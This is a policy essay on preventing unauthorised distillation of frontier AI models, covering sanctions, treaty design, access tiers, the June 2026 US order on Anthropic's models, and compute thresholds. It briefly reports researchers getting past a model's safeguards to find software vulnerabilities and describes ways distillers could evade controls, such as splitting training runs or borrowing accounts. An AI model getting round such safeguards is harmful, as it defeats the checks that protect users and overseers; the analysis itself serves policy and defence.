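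US officials have threatened sanctions more than they have imposed them. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025 on national-security grounds. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies engaged in covert, industrial-scale distillation could face sanctions and placement on the Entity List (IIPLA, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms of Sanctions*). Zhou writes that by mid-October no company had been added to the list for distillation.

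The penalties since then have been for conduct other than distillation. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, but IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the case concerned Ding's theft from Google. In November the Commerce Department put an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six other companies on the Entity List because it suspected them of diverting AI chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Existing law covers file theft and chip smuggling, but distillation doesn't fit it well.

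China protested even these limited steps. Its commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke both the October sanctions and an order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, and it promised "all necessary measures" in response, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) compares the administration's earlier plans for information sharing and diplomatic warnings with two decades of ineffective American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property.

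So far the companies' own defences seem to have achieved more than the law. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. This is a single anonymous account, but it concerns a real delay, and no comparable account credits a lawsuit or a sanction.

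### What a treaty would add

A joint project's members could write a ban on unauthorised distillation into their treaty. Each state would make the practice illegal at home and investigate when the project asked. A state that did neither would lose access.

The main advantage of national law over a contract is that it binds everyone in the country, so it can cover a reseller, a vendor of saved conversations and the laboratory that buys them. It can prohibit knowingly training on the project's outputs without permission, so a case would not depend on showing that copyrighted work or a trade secret was taken. Investigators can demand a laboratory's training records, which the provider never sees, and these would show whether the laboratory used the outputs. A court in the developer's own country can also enforce its judgment.

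The word "knowingly" is needed because any developer that trains on web pages will take in some answers from the project's models by accident. It also gives a guilty developer a defence, since the developer can buy its data through a vendor without asking where it came from. Legislators could address this by requiring large developers to keep records of the sources of their training data.

The treaty itself would have to define the banned conduct. If it banned whatever the operator's terms of service prohibit, as the introduced text of H.R. 8283 partly does for American companies, the operator could change every member's criminal law by revising those terms. Anthropic's word "competing" would also not suit a project whose purpose is safety, because the concern there is how capable a student model becomes, whether or not anybody sells it.

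Members would also have to agree on what distillation their own laboratories may do. A state that joined to build an AI industry would want permission to distil. The treaty could license distillation for some uses, such as small models for hospitals or minority languages, and forbid using it to train general-purpose models. Licensed distillation would still spread the models' capabilities, but the project would know who was doing it and could limit the number of exchanges.

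A treaty doesn't bind states that never agreed to it, and most of the developers that US companies accuse of distillation would probably be in such states. Members could still act against resellers and account suppliers on their own territory. The project could also bargain with non-members by adding a duty to prevent distillation to Forethought's conditions for good standing, which concern large training runs and attacks on members. This would influence governments that value their access to the models, but would have little effect on any that had already lost it.

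### Proving a breach

The government that investigates an accused laboratory may also fund it. The project would hold the access logs, the state would hold or could obtain the training records, and each would have reasons not to share them. The signs listed in H.R. 8283, such as coordinated accounts and a suspicious schedule, can justify an inquiry, but legitimate testing can also produce several of them.

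A workable treaty would probably need two standards of proof. A laboratory whose traffic looked suspicious would have to preserve its records and show them to inspectors from several members. The project would suspend access only if the inspectors found answers from the project's models in the training data, or if the laboratory refused to let them look. Treating refusal as a breach means the project does not have to prove distillation when the laboratory controls all the evidence. Laboratories would object that foreign inspectors could learn their methods, and some members would side with them.

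### The nuclear precedent

States already share nuclear technology on conditions. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act generally requires an agreement with the recipient country before American companies can export reactors or fuel. The recipient promises to use them peacefully, to accept international inspection and not to pass them on without American consent. The United States can demand them back if the recipient tests a nuclear explosive. The conditions also apply to material that a supplied reactor produces, especially plutonium. A treaty on AI could similarly apply the project's conditions to student models, because they are trained on the project's outputs.

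India's use of a Canadian reactor shows how such promises can fail. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply the research reactor and the United States the heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. In 1974 India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear explosion, which it maintained was peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions. In 2008 the group exempted India from its requirement that recipients open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and in 2010 Canada signed a new nuclear agreement with India, which had kept its weapons.

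A vague promise would cause the same trouble for a joint project. A member accused of distilling the model could say that it had only been evaluating the model, or that its student model was for research. Canada also needed the other exporting countries to act, because a ban by Canada alone would have sent India to another supplier. A joint project would likewise need the private companies with comparable models to refuse the customers it had cut off.

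Nuclear safeguards are a poor model for controls on distillation, mainly because text can't be accounted for as plutonium can. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and if a country diverts some, its accounts no longer balance. Copying a model's answer removes nothing, so there is no shortfall to find. The International Atomic Energy Agency also treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, but there is no equivalent threshold for text. In the s1 experiment, a thousand well-chosen reasoning traces were enough to change a student model's mathematics scores, while sixteen million exchanges would be far too few for pre-training.

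A nuclear customer can get electricity while the plutonium stays in the spent fuel under inspection. A model's answers are both the service and the material a distiller needs, so inspectors can't withhold the material without withholding the service. Returning the material is not a remedy either. A state can ship nuclear fuel back, but deleting a student model is weak evidence that no copies remain, since a copy fits on a few disks.

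### The cost of cutting off a member

A penalty deters a laboratory only if the laboratory expects to suffer it. Let *G* be the gain from distilling, *d* the chance that the project proves it, *r* the chance that the members then impose the penalty, and *L* the loss to the laboratory. A laboratory that cares only about money will be deterred if

*d* × *r* × *L* > *G*

In the earlier example, a laboratory spent $7 million on outputs and saved $50 million in development, a gain of $43 million. If the project proves three in ten cases and members impose the penalty in one in five of those, the penalty must exceed about $720 million to outweigh the gain. If they impose it in four in five, about $180 million is enough. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why a moderate penalty can deter better than a severe one that members are unwilling to impose.

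Expelling a whole state is severe and often punishes the wrong people. Hospitals and schools would lose the model because of what one laboratory did, while the laboratory kept its student model. If expulsion needed the consent of two thirds of Forethought's nine founders, the accused state and three allies could block it. Members would also worry about losing the state's money, chips or vote, as the Trump administration worried about relations with Beijing when it held back the listing of DeepSeek.

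Members would be more willing to suspend the laboratory alone, fine it, or reduce the state's quota of exchanges until it cooperated. They would also want protection against arbitrary penalties. The state hosting the servers could cut the others off without any finding of a breach, as the US government did to Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026. A member that feared this would have good reason to distil the model while it still had access.

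## Access tiers for member states and the public

A project needs penalties less if few users have the kind of access a distiller wants. It can sort users into access tiers, each with its own model, interface and limits. Companies already do this for dangerous subjects such as cyberattacks, and their experience suggests which limits work and whom they burden.

### What a tier can vary

Every tier needs a rule about who may join. Admitting only named people or vetted organisations keeps distillers from getting cheap accounts, but a distiller who passes the checks still gets everything the tier offers. Honest users face paperwork and delay, and some can't produce the documents at all. OpenAI has moved towards such checks in cybersecurity, where, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), it now focuses less on restricting what its models do and more on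 verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

The project can also give a tier an older or smaller model, which withholds whatever the newest one does better. If outsiders can already download an equally good model, they gain almost nothing by training on the older one's answers. How much honest users lose depends on the task. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scores only slightly below the stronger Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming (45.5% against 49.1%), but about half as high on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work (21.3% against 41.3%).

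Under subject limits, the project refuses certain requests or passes them to a weaker model, so a distiller can't collect transcripts of the best model breaking into a network or planning a biology experiment. But the accused developers mostly collected transcripts of coding and tool use, which a project can hardly refuse to help with. Subject limits hurt specialists most, because they lose the model in their own field.

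Users collect answers more slowly through a chat window than through an API. Under supervised use on site, people work at the project's own terminals and take away only what its staff have reviewed, much as statistical offices let researchers study confidential records. A distiller could collect very little this way, but honest users have to travel to the site and can't connect the model to their own software, so a hospital couldn't build a service on it. Results-only access is the most restrictive, because users never see an exchange with the model.

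A project can loosen one of these limits while tightening another. It might let a vetted team use the newest model for research on viruses, and let anyone use an older model through an API.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed an access tier defined by nationality alone. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff.

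Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Neither concern was about distillation. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

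The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not determine customers' citizenship from their network addresses or payment cards, so it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The order made no exception for allies. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders a model with strong hacking skills so they can find flaws in their own systems. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had reportedly received access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). More than 100 security executives and experts asked the government to ease the order, saying it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration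 to Ease Restrictions* (2026).

The government began to relax the order on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at over 100 companies and federal agencies, all in the United States. Earlier that month, about 200 firms had access through Glasswing, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Fable 5, the version for the general public, remained unavailable.

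On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also reports that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

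Foreign partners waited longer than American organisations for access to Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating the model's return to its international partners. Two months later, Anthropic also released the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations first.

A joint project could prevent a shutdown like this by checking nationality before opening accounts, but nationality would be a poor way to define a tier because most large organisations employ foreigners. Mayer Brown mentions a customer with employees in Canada that sued to overturn the order. The Commerce Department stopped sorting people by nationality when it let the trusted partners keep their foreign staff. An organisation is easier to hold responsible, since it knows its employees, controls their devices and can lose its access if they misuse the model.

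Checking nationality is also a poor way to identify distillers, since they can pay citizens of member states for access to their accounts. A passport check would miss those distillers but shut out a Brazilian doctor working in a Tokyo hospital.

The order also did political damage. In a letter of 3 August published by the U.S. Senate (2026), five senators warned that allies may doubt whether American models will be available when they need them, and may turn to Chinese ones. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Forethought would put actual kill switches in the project's data centres and give the leaders of every founding member access to them, to stop the United States from seizing the models. If any founder could use them alone, nine governments instead of one could cut everybody off. A hospital deciding whether to depend on the model would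 want the treaty to require notice and a vote before a shutdown, at least outside emergencies.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's current access tiers depend mainly on the subject of the request and the user's organisation. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which passes restricted requests to an Opus model. Vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for Mythos, which answers more of those requests itself.

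Anthropic deliberately made Fable's first safeguards overcautious. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the original Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus, although the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions overall. The company has since narrowed them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the biology filter now triggers 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions, and that programmers should see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filter. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them. Requests involving life sciences research and development still go to Opus.

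The access tiers affect some users much more than others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research, the 5.2 versions scored less than one point apart. Most users therefore lose little, but a scientist designing a drug loses most of what the newest model would have added and has to join the vetted programme to get it back.

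Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes what vetting involves, at three levels:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own or its clients' systems, though work for clients needs separate approval. Only organisations can apply. They need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of skill, and may enrol up to 75 people. Reviews take two weeks or more.
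- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

The limits on headcount rule out large campaigns but not small ones. Twenty-five people each sending 100 exchanges a day would collect 10,000 transcripts in four days, the number Anthropic thinks a successful attack needs. They would need more than 17 years to reach the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report. Investigators would also have only 25 people to question. The two upper levels ban API keys, which stops the trade in stolen keys.

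OpenAI similarly gives verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer security requests, and it offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The company admits that its normal safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

These programmes exist mainly to prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons. They keep distillers from getting the most dangerous transcripts, but Fable still writes software and runs agents for anyone who pays. To keep outside developers from copying its models' general abilities, a joint project would also have to restrict the model or the interface.

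### Founders, members and the public

Suppose a project takes its membership from Forethought's plan and also serves the public everywhere else, including countries in good standing. Its tiers might look like this:

| | Founding members | Other members | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Named teams in vetted organisations | Vetted organisations | Anyone with a verified account |
| Model | Newest | Newest in chat, previous generation by API | Previous generation or a small model |
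| Subjects | All, with extra vetting for cyber and biology | General; results-only for cyber and biology | General |
| Interface | API within a national quota; supervised access to reasoning traces | Chat; API within a national quota | Chat and API |

The public tier has too many users for the project to police closely, so it contains only what the project can accept having copied. The newest model is available by API in nine countries. If one of them shelters a developer who distills the model, strict rules for everyone else will not stop its capabilities from being copied.

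The risk of distillation therefore depends heavily on the number of states in the top tier. Suppose each state independently has a 5% chance per year of sheltering a successful distiller. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95^*n* for *n* states, or 37% for nine states and 79% for thirty. The 5% is invented, but the chance rises quickly with the number of states for any plausible figure. The other members' chat access adds some risk too, since a distiller can automate a chat window, though it would collect outputs more slowly and within a smaller quota.

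### Three hard cases

A founding member's science ministry might use the model and also fund a national AI laboratory. Forethought proposes that members ban frontier training outside the project, but the laboratory could still train smaller models. The project could give the ministry's teams access but not the laboratory, as Anthropic lets a company enable cyber access for one workspace and not another. But the same minister oversees both, so the ministry could collect the model's outputs for the laboratory, and a thousand extra exchanges a day would be hard to notice in a large ministry's traffic.

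Privacy rules make distillation harder to police. Anthropic is introducing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers keep their data on infrastructure they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Ministries would like that arrangement, but a government suspected of distilling would then review its own traffic, so the project would need an inspector from another member state.

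Shutting the laboratory out entirely might also backfire, because it would have a strong reason to borrow the ministry's accounts. Giving it an open tier of its own would probably work better, with supervised use for testing the model and a licensed quota of answers for training small ones. The laboratory would then risk losing that access if it cheated. If the government refused inspection as well, the project could only offer the whole country an older model or finished results, and a founder would be unlikely to vote for that.

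A university in a member state may want to use the newest model in joint research with a laboratory in a non-member state. A nationality rule would exclude both the partner and the university's own foreign doctoral students. The June compromise suggests a better rule, which is to admit the university and hold it responsible for its staff, whatever their nationality.

However, the partner abroad isn't on the university's staff. In Anthropic's programme, approval doesn't carry over to another organisation, and at the top two levels a customer can add only people from the team named in its application. Under a similar rule, the university could share data, conclusions and finished code with its partner, but not logins or saved conversations.

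Saved conversations are the most likely leak, because research groups keep their work in shared folders. Twenty researchers each saving 50 exchanges a day for 200 working days would accumulate 200,000, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The project could store the conversations itself and let researchers export only results. This would hurt the science somewhat, because outsiders can't fully check a study without seeing the researchers' prompts and the model's replies.

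A small state may have a right to use the model but no one who can deploy it. Dennis and colleagues point out that people need digital infrastructure and other resources to benefit fully from access. The state's health ministry might therefore hire a foreign company to build and run a system for its hospitals. The company would hold the ministry's credentials and logs, much as an access reseller would, and if it served ten such states, it could pool their quotas.

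Anthropic vets the contractor directly. When an organisation relies on outside security testers, the testing firm itself must apply and get separate approval for each service it sells. A joint project could do the same, give the contractor a separate account for each client state, and forbid it to combine the logs. But if the project then suspended the contractor for distilling, hospitals in ten countries would lose their system through no fault of their own. Each client state should therefore hold the right of access, so that it can switch to another approved contractor, and the project should have its own staff to keep essential services running during the switch.

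### What survives results-only access

Results-only access already exists on a small scale. Anthropic's cyber programme allows a "managed service", in which a security firm's staff use Claude on a customer's behalf. The customer receives finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. A joint project could employ such staff itself and offer the same service to whole countries.

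A drug candidate keeps almost all its value under this arrangement. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body and are often the first step towards a medicine. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. A health ministry could take such designs to its own laboratory without having an account.

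The designs would also leak very little about the model. A protein of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, carries at most 100 × log₂ 20 ≈ 432 bits of information, or 54 bytes. It doesn't show the skills a distiller would want to copy, such as choosing the design tools and recovering from failed attempts. Thousands of designs with their test results could still help train a specialised protein model, so the project should count the designs it hands over.

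A mathematical proof also keeps its value. The recipient can check it without trusting the project, and a computer can check it if it is written in a formal language. But a proof reveals more than a protein does, because it contains the steps, and student models learn mostly from steps. It leaves out the failed attempts that a reasoning trace would include. One proof would teach a student model very little, but a few thousand would be a respectable training set, given that the s1 experiment used only 1,000 worked solutions.

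Some software work can also be done without giving recipients access to the model, if the task is clear and they can test the result. Mythos 5.1 rewrote parts of seven open-source biology models so that they ran up to 2.5 times as fast with identical outputs, and biologists can use the faster versions without using Claude. Results can also be released to everyone at once. Anthropic used Fable 5.1 to make a detailed elevation map of a third of Venus and released it under an open licence.

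Tutoring doesn't work if users receive only results. A good tutor responds to the mistake a pupil has just made, and without that exchange the pupil would have the equivalent of a textbook. Everyday programming doesn't work for much the same reason. A programmer asks for a small change, runs the program, notices something wrong and asks again, perhaps fifty times a day.

Human review would also be far too slow for everyday work. If a ministry's 1,000 staff each sent 50 requests a day and a reviewer spent five minutes on each result, the project would need about 520 full-time reviewers for that ministry alone.

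The loss is smaller than it looks for tutoring, because a child learning fractions doesn't need the newest model, and the public tier can supply an older one. Programming is a harder problem, because programmers benefit from each better model and distillers want programmers' transcripts. Much of the conflict between sharing access and preventing leakage therefore concerns interactive programming with the newest model. A state that mainly wants medicines can have useful access with little leakage.

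Even where the results are just as good, recipients still have to explain their problem to the project's staff, which a defence ministry may be unwilling to do. They also have to wait their turn, and somebody has to decide whether a treatment for sleeping sickness comes before a better battery. If the founders decide, they will tend to put their own priorities first.

### Do tiers bring back the inequality?

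Governments share AI partly so that poorer countries don't fall further behind, but the three-tier project gives rich countries the newest model and most of the world an old one. Forethought concedes that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international governance.

Prices and security requirements widen the gap in access. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that a $20 monthly subscription would take at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country. A ministry there may also be unable to afford the background checks and managed devices that a large bank already has. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones. Threatening to move a state to a lower access tier would be an easy way to do this.

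The best defense of access tiers is that they mainly restrict the means of copying the model, and countries can receive most of its benefits in other ways. The project can give every country the same drug candidates on the same day, and it can share money. Forethought's proposal reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, with half split equally among them and half divided by population. If the project had to choose between full access for everyone and no access for outsiders, it would probably choose no access for outsiders.

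That reply works for medicines and income, but not for technological self-determination. A country that wants to build its own AI wants the means to do so, which the lower tiers withhold. The project could help by training the country's engineers and licensing small models to it, but the project can't hand over what a developer needs to catch up and still keep its own lead.

A project can at least make its tiers less permanent and less arbitrary by publishing the conditions for moving up, such as accepting inspections and policing resellers, and by paying for poorer states to meet them. An independent panel should decide whether a state has met the conditions, because if the decision were put to an ordinary vote under Forethought's rules, the United States could decide every promotion and demotion alone.

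## The chips and base models an outside developer still needs

The argument's third premise is that outside developers who get past the access tiers and collect millions of answers can use them to train a model. Besides the answers, they need a base model, chips to train it on and people who know how to train it.

### The computing that distillation takes

Developers usually estimate the computing needed to train a language model as

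*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Only active parameters count because many large models use a small part of themselves for each token.

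DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning the same model on 32 billion distilled tokens, roughly the size of the collection Anthropic reported in February, would take about 7.1 × 10^21 operations, or about 460 times fewer.

DeepSeek's official training run took 2.788 million GPU hours, so the same chips could do the fine-tuning in about 6,000 GPU hours, or six hours on a thousand chips. At $2 per GPU hour, the rate implied by DeepSeek's published cost, the fine-tuning would cost $12,000, whereas the answers would have cost about $580,000 at early 2025 prices. A developer would probably repeat the training with different selections of data, but twenty attempts would still cost less than half as much as the answers.

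Reinforcement learning takes more computing than fine-tuning. The student generates each attempt, at about 2*N* operations per token, and then trains on it at 6*N*. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run involved about 5.3 million attempts. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, such a run would take about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, more than twice as many as the fine-tuning. The chip time would rise even more, because a model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip idle.

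When a teacher model grades a student model's attempts, the grading runs on the provider's chips and the distiller pays per request. Anthropic gives no estimate of how much computing DeepSeek needed to train on Claude's grades.

Training an agent also takes ordinary computers for it to practise on. 许 (2026) reports in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and evaluating Kimi K3. A sandbox is an isolated temporary computer in which the agent can install software, edit files and run tests. Moonshot created about fifteen sandboxes for every exchange with Claude that Anthropic attributed to it in February. The two numbers measure different things, but they suggest that K3 learned a great deal from its own practice.

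### Downloading a base model

A distiller can skip pre-training if someone else has published a good base model. The weights of Moonshot's K3 have been free to download since 27 July 2026, and 许 notes that outside developers can fine-tune them. Moonshot did not release its training data, its reward models or parts of its training software. A distiller can do without the data by training on the teacher's answers instead.

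Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, and 李 calculates that storing them at two bytes each takes 5.56 terabytes, which would fill about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training also requires storing the corrections to each parameter and other intermediate results, which brings the total to tens of terabytes. If the total were 40 terabytes, a developer would need 500 of these chips just to hold it.

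A government or a mid-sized company could afford to rent 500 chips. Fine-tuning K3 on 32 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, or 17,000 GPU hours at the speed DeepSeek achieved. On 500 chips, that would take a day and a half and cost about $34,000. A developer with less money could freeze most of the weights and train a small set of added ones, or start from a smaller open model.

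An outside developer can rent chips more easily than it can hire skilled staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and cites a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Distilling into an existing model takes less skill than building a frontier model, but it is still easy to do badly, as the failed experiments with mismatched teachers show.

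AI may be easing this shortage. Moonshot reports on its Kimi blog that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation (speeding up the small programs that run on the chips). Few engineers are good at this, but a developer with access to a strong model can get some of the missing expertise from it.

### What is known about K3's hardware

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning most of it is divided into small networks called experts. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so about 104 billion of its parameters are active at a time, nearly three times as many as in V3.

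According to 李, Moonshot hasn't disclosed the number and type of chips it used for the main training run, how long they ran or how many tokens it trained K3 on. If it used the 20 trillion tokens that Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin mentioned when he praised its optimiser, pre-training took about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times V3's total. At V3's speed, 4,000 chips would have needed a little under four months.

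That fits 李's guess that Moonshot had several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but no large installation of the newer GB200 systems. 李 bases this guess on the assumption that Moonshot's resources resemble DeepSeek's.

The Kimi blog mentions Nvidia's H200 and another vendor's processors only as the hardware for a test in which K3 and rival models had to speed up code. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, likewise describes them as a test environment. Moonshot also measured one of its published components on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Moonshot evidently had some of these chips, but may have trained K3 on others. James (2026), in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3*, goes further than the evidence in writing that Moonshot's disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia chips and a second, unnamed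 supplier.

Moonshot was short of chips for serving customers. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that so many people signed up after Kimi K3 launched that the company had to suspend new subscriptions. The shortage didn't stop development, though. Deutscher's *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters* (2026) reports that Moonshot released a successor with 3 trillion parameters in October.

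### Are chips or answers the tighter limit?

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls. In its view, strong models from Chinese companies with few chips depend significantly on capabilities extracted from American models, so people shouldn't conclude from them that the controls have failed or that developers can innovate their way around a chip shortage. Anthropic adds that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting them limits distillation as well as direct training.

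Chip controls do little to limit plain fine-tuning on another model's answers. The provider's chips generate the answers, and the distiller needs only about 6,000 GPU hours to train on 32 billion tokens of them. No plausible export control would stop a large Chinese company from getting a thousand chips for six hours. Chip controls matter much more for the base model, the reinforcement learning that follows fine-tuning, and the many experiments needed to find out what works. They therefore limit the quality of a distilled model more than the amount a developer can distil.

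Fedasiuk thinks Washington overestimates how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. He attributes R1's efficiency gain mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and credits Moonshot with developing its own method for coordinating many agents. He expects that ending covert extraction would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

K3's history supports his view. DIGITIMES traces the model to months of work on architecture and training. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, described that work at an Nvidia conference in March 2026, three months before Claude Fable 5 came out. The computing estimates also support it. At 2,000 tokens each, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would contain 6.8 billion tokens, and training K3 on them would take about one three-thousandth of the computing estimated for its pre-training.

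A small share of the computing can still produce much of a particular skill, as the s1 experiment showed for competition mathematics with a thousand examples. It is therefore better to compare how much computing each factor saved. According to a statement that 李 reproduces, Moonshot achieved its 2.5-fold efficiency gain with limited computing power. Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving, which is similar in size, but this guess isn't specific to K3.

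If the guess is right, answers and chips partly substitute for each other. A developer whose distilled data saves two thirds of the computing for some skill can train that skill as well as a developer with three times the chips and no distilled data. But the saving only multiplies what a developer's existing chips can do, so a developer with no chips gains nothing. K3's strength probably comes more from its base model and Moonshot's chips than from Claude's answers, since Moonshot could have built a good model without the answers but could have done little with them alone.

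The third premise is therefore true of the developers a joint project would worry about most. All six companies named in the American advisory already have base models, chips and experienced staff. Laboratories in most other countries don't, but published weights let them skip the most expensive step.

### Training limits in draft treaties

Forethought's limit on training outside a joint project is far too high to prevent distillation. To remain in good standing, a country must not attempt an unauthorised training run above 10^27 operations. Fine-tuning V3 on 32 billion tokens takes about 1/140,000 of that compute. K3's pre-training, on the estimate above, would have taken 1/80 of it, so a country in good standing could develop a model comparable to K3 and then distil the project's model into it.

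Other drafts set thresholds for different purposes. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a Moratorium Threshold, above which states would not develop AI systems, and a separate Danger Threshold that would trigger regulation. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt frontier development, perhaps for decades. It suggests a globally monitored development project as one condition for eventually lifting the halt.

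The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The draft defines a training run broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sets a stricter limit of 10^23 for training a model further after pre-training, because between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 already existed in mid-2025 by the group's count, many with public weights. Scher and colleagues write that a treaty can't stop people from using those models but can stop large modifications.

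The table applies these limits to several training runs. It assumes 10,000 tokens for each of the thousand traces in the first row.

| Training run | Operations | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning traces | 2 × 10^18 | No oversight |
| Fine-tuning V3 on 32 billion tokens | 7.1 × 10^21 | No oversight |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero | 1.6 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
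| Fine-tuning K3 on 32 billion tokens | 2 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Fine-tuning K3 on 400 billion tokens | 2.5 × 10^23 | Banned |
| Pre-training V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Pre-training K3 on 20 trillion tokens | 1.25 × 10^25 | Banned |

The draft would therefore stop anyone from building a new base model like V3 but allow most distillation into an old one. It would prohibit the largest distillation campaigns. Lambert's upper estimate of the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected together was 400 billion tokens, and training K3 on that much would break the ban. But a distiller could avoid the ban by splitting the data across many smaller runs, unless the treaty added up all the training on one model.

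A treaty that limits total training compute also has to specify which training counts. A reader's comment on MIRI's post about the thresholds notes that California's law defines a frontier model by a total of 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. If a treaty also counted the original pre-training, a hospital that slightly adapted a large open model would exceed the limit before it began, but if it counted only the new training, most distillers would stay below the limit. The MIRI draft's separate threshold for post-training is a reasonable compromise, but it works only for training that uses a lot of compute.

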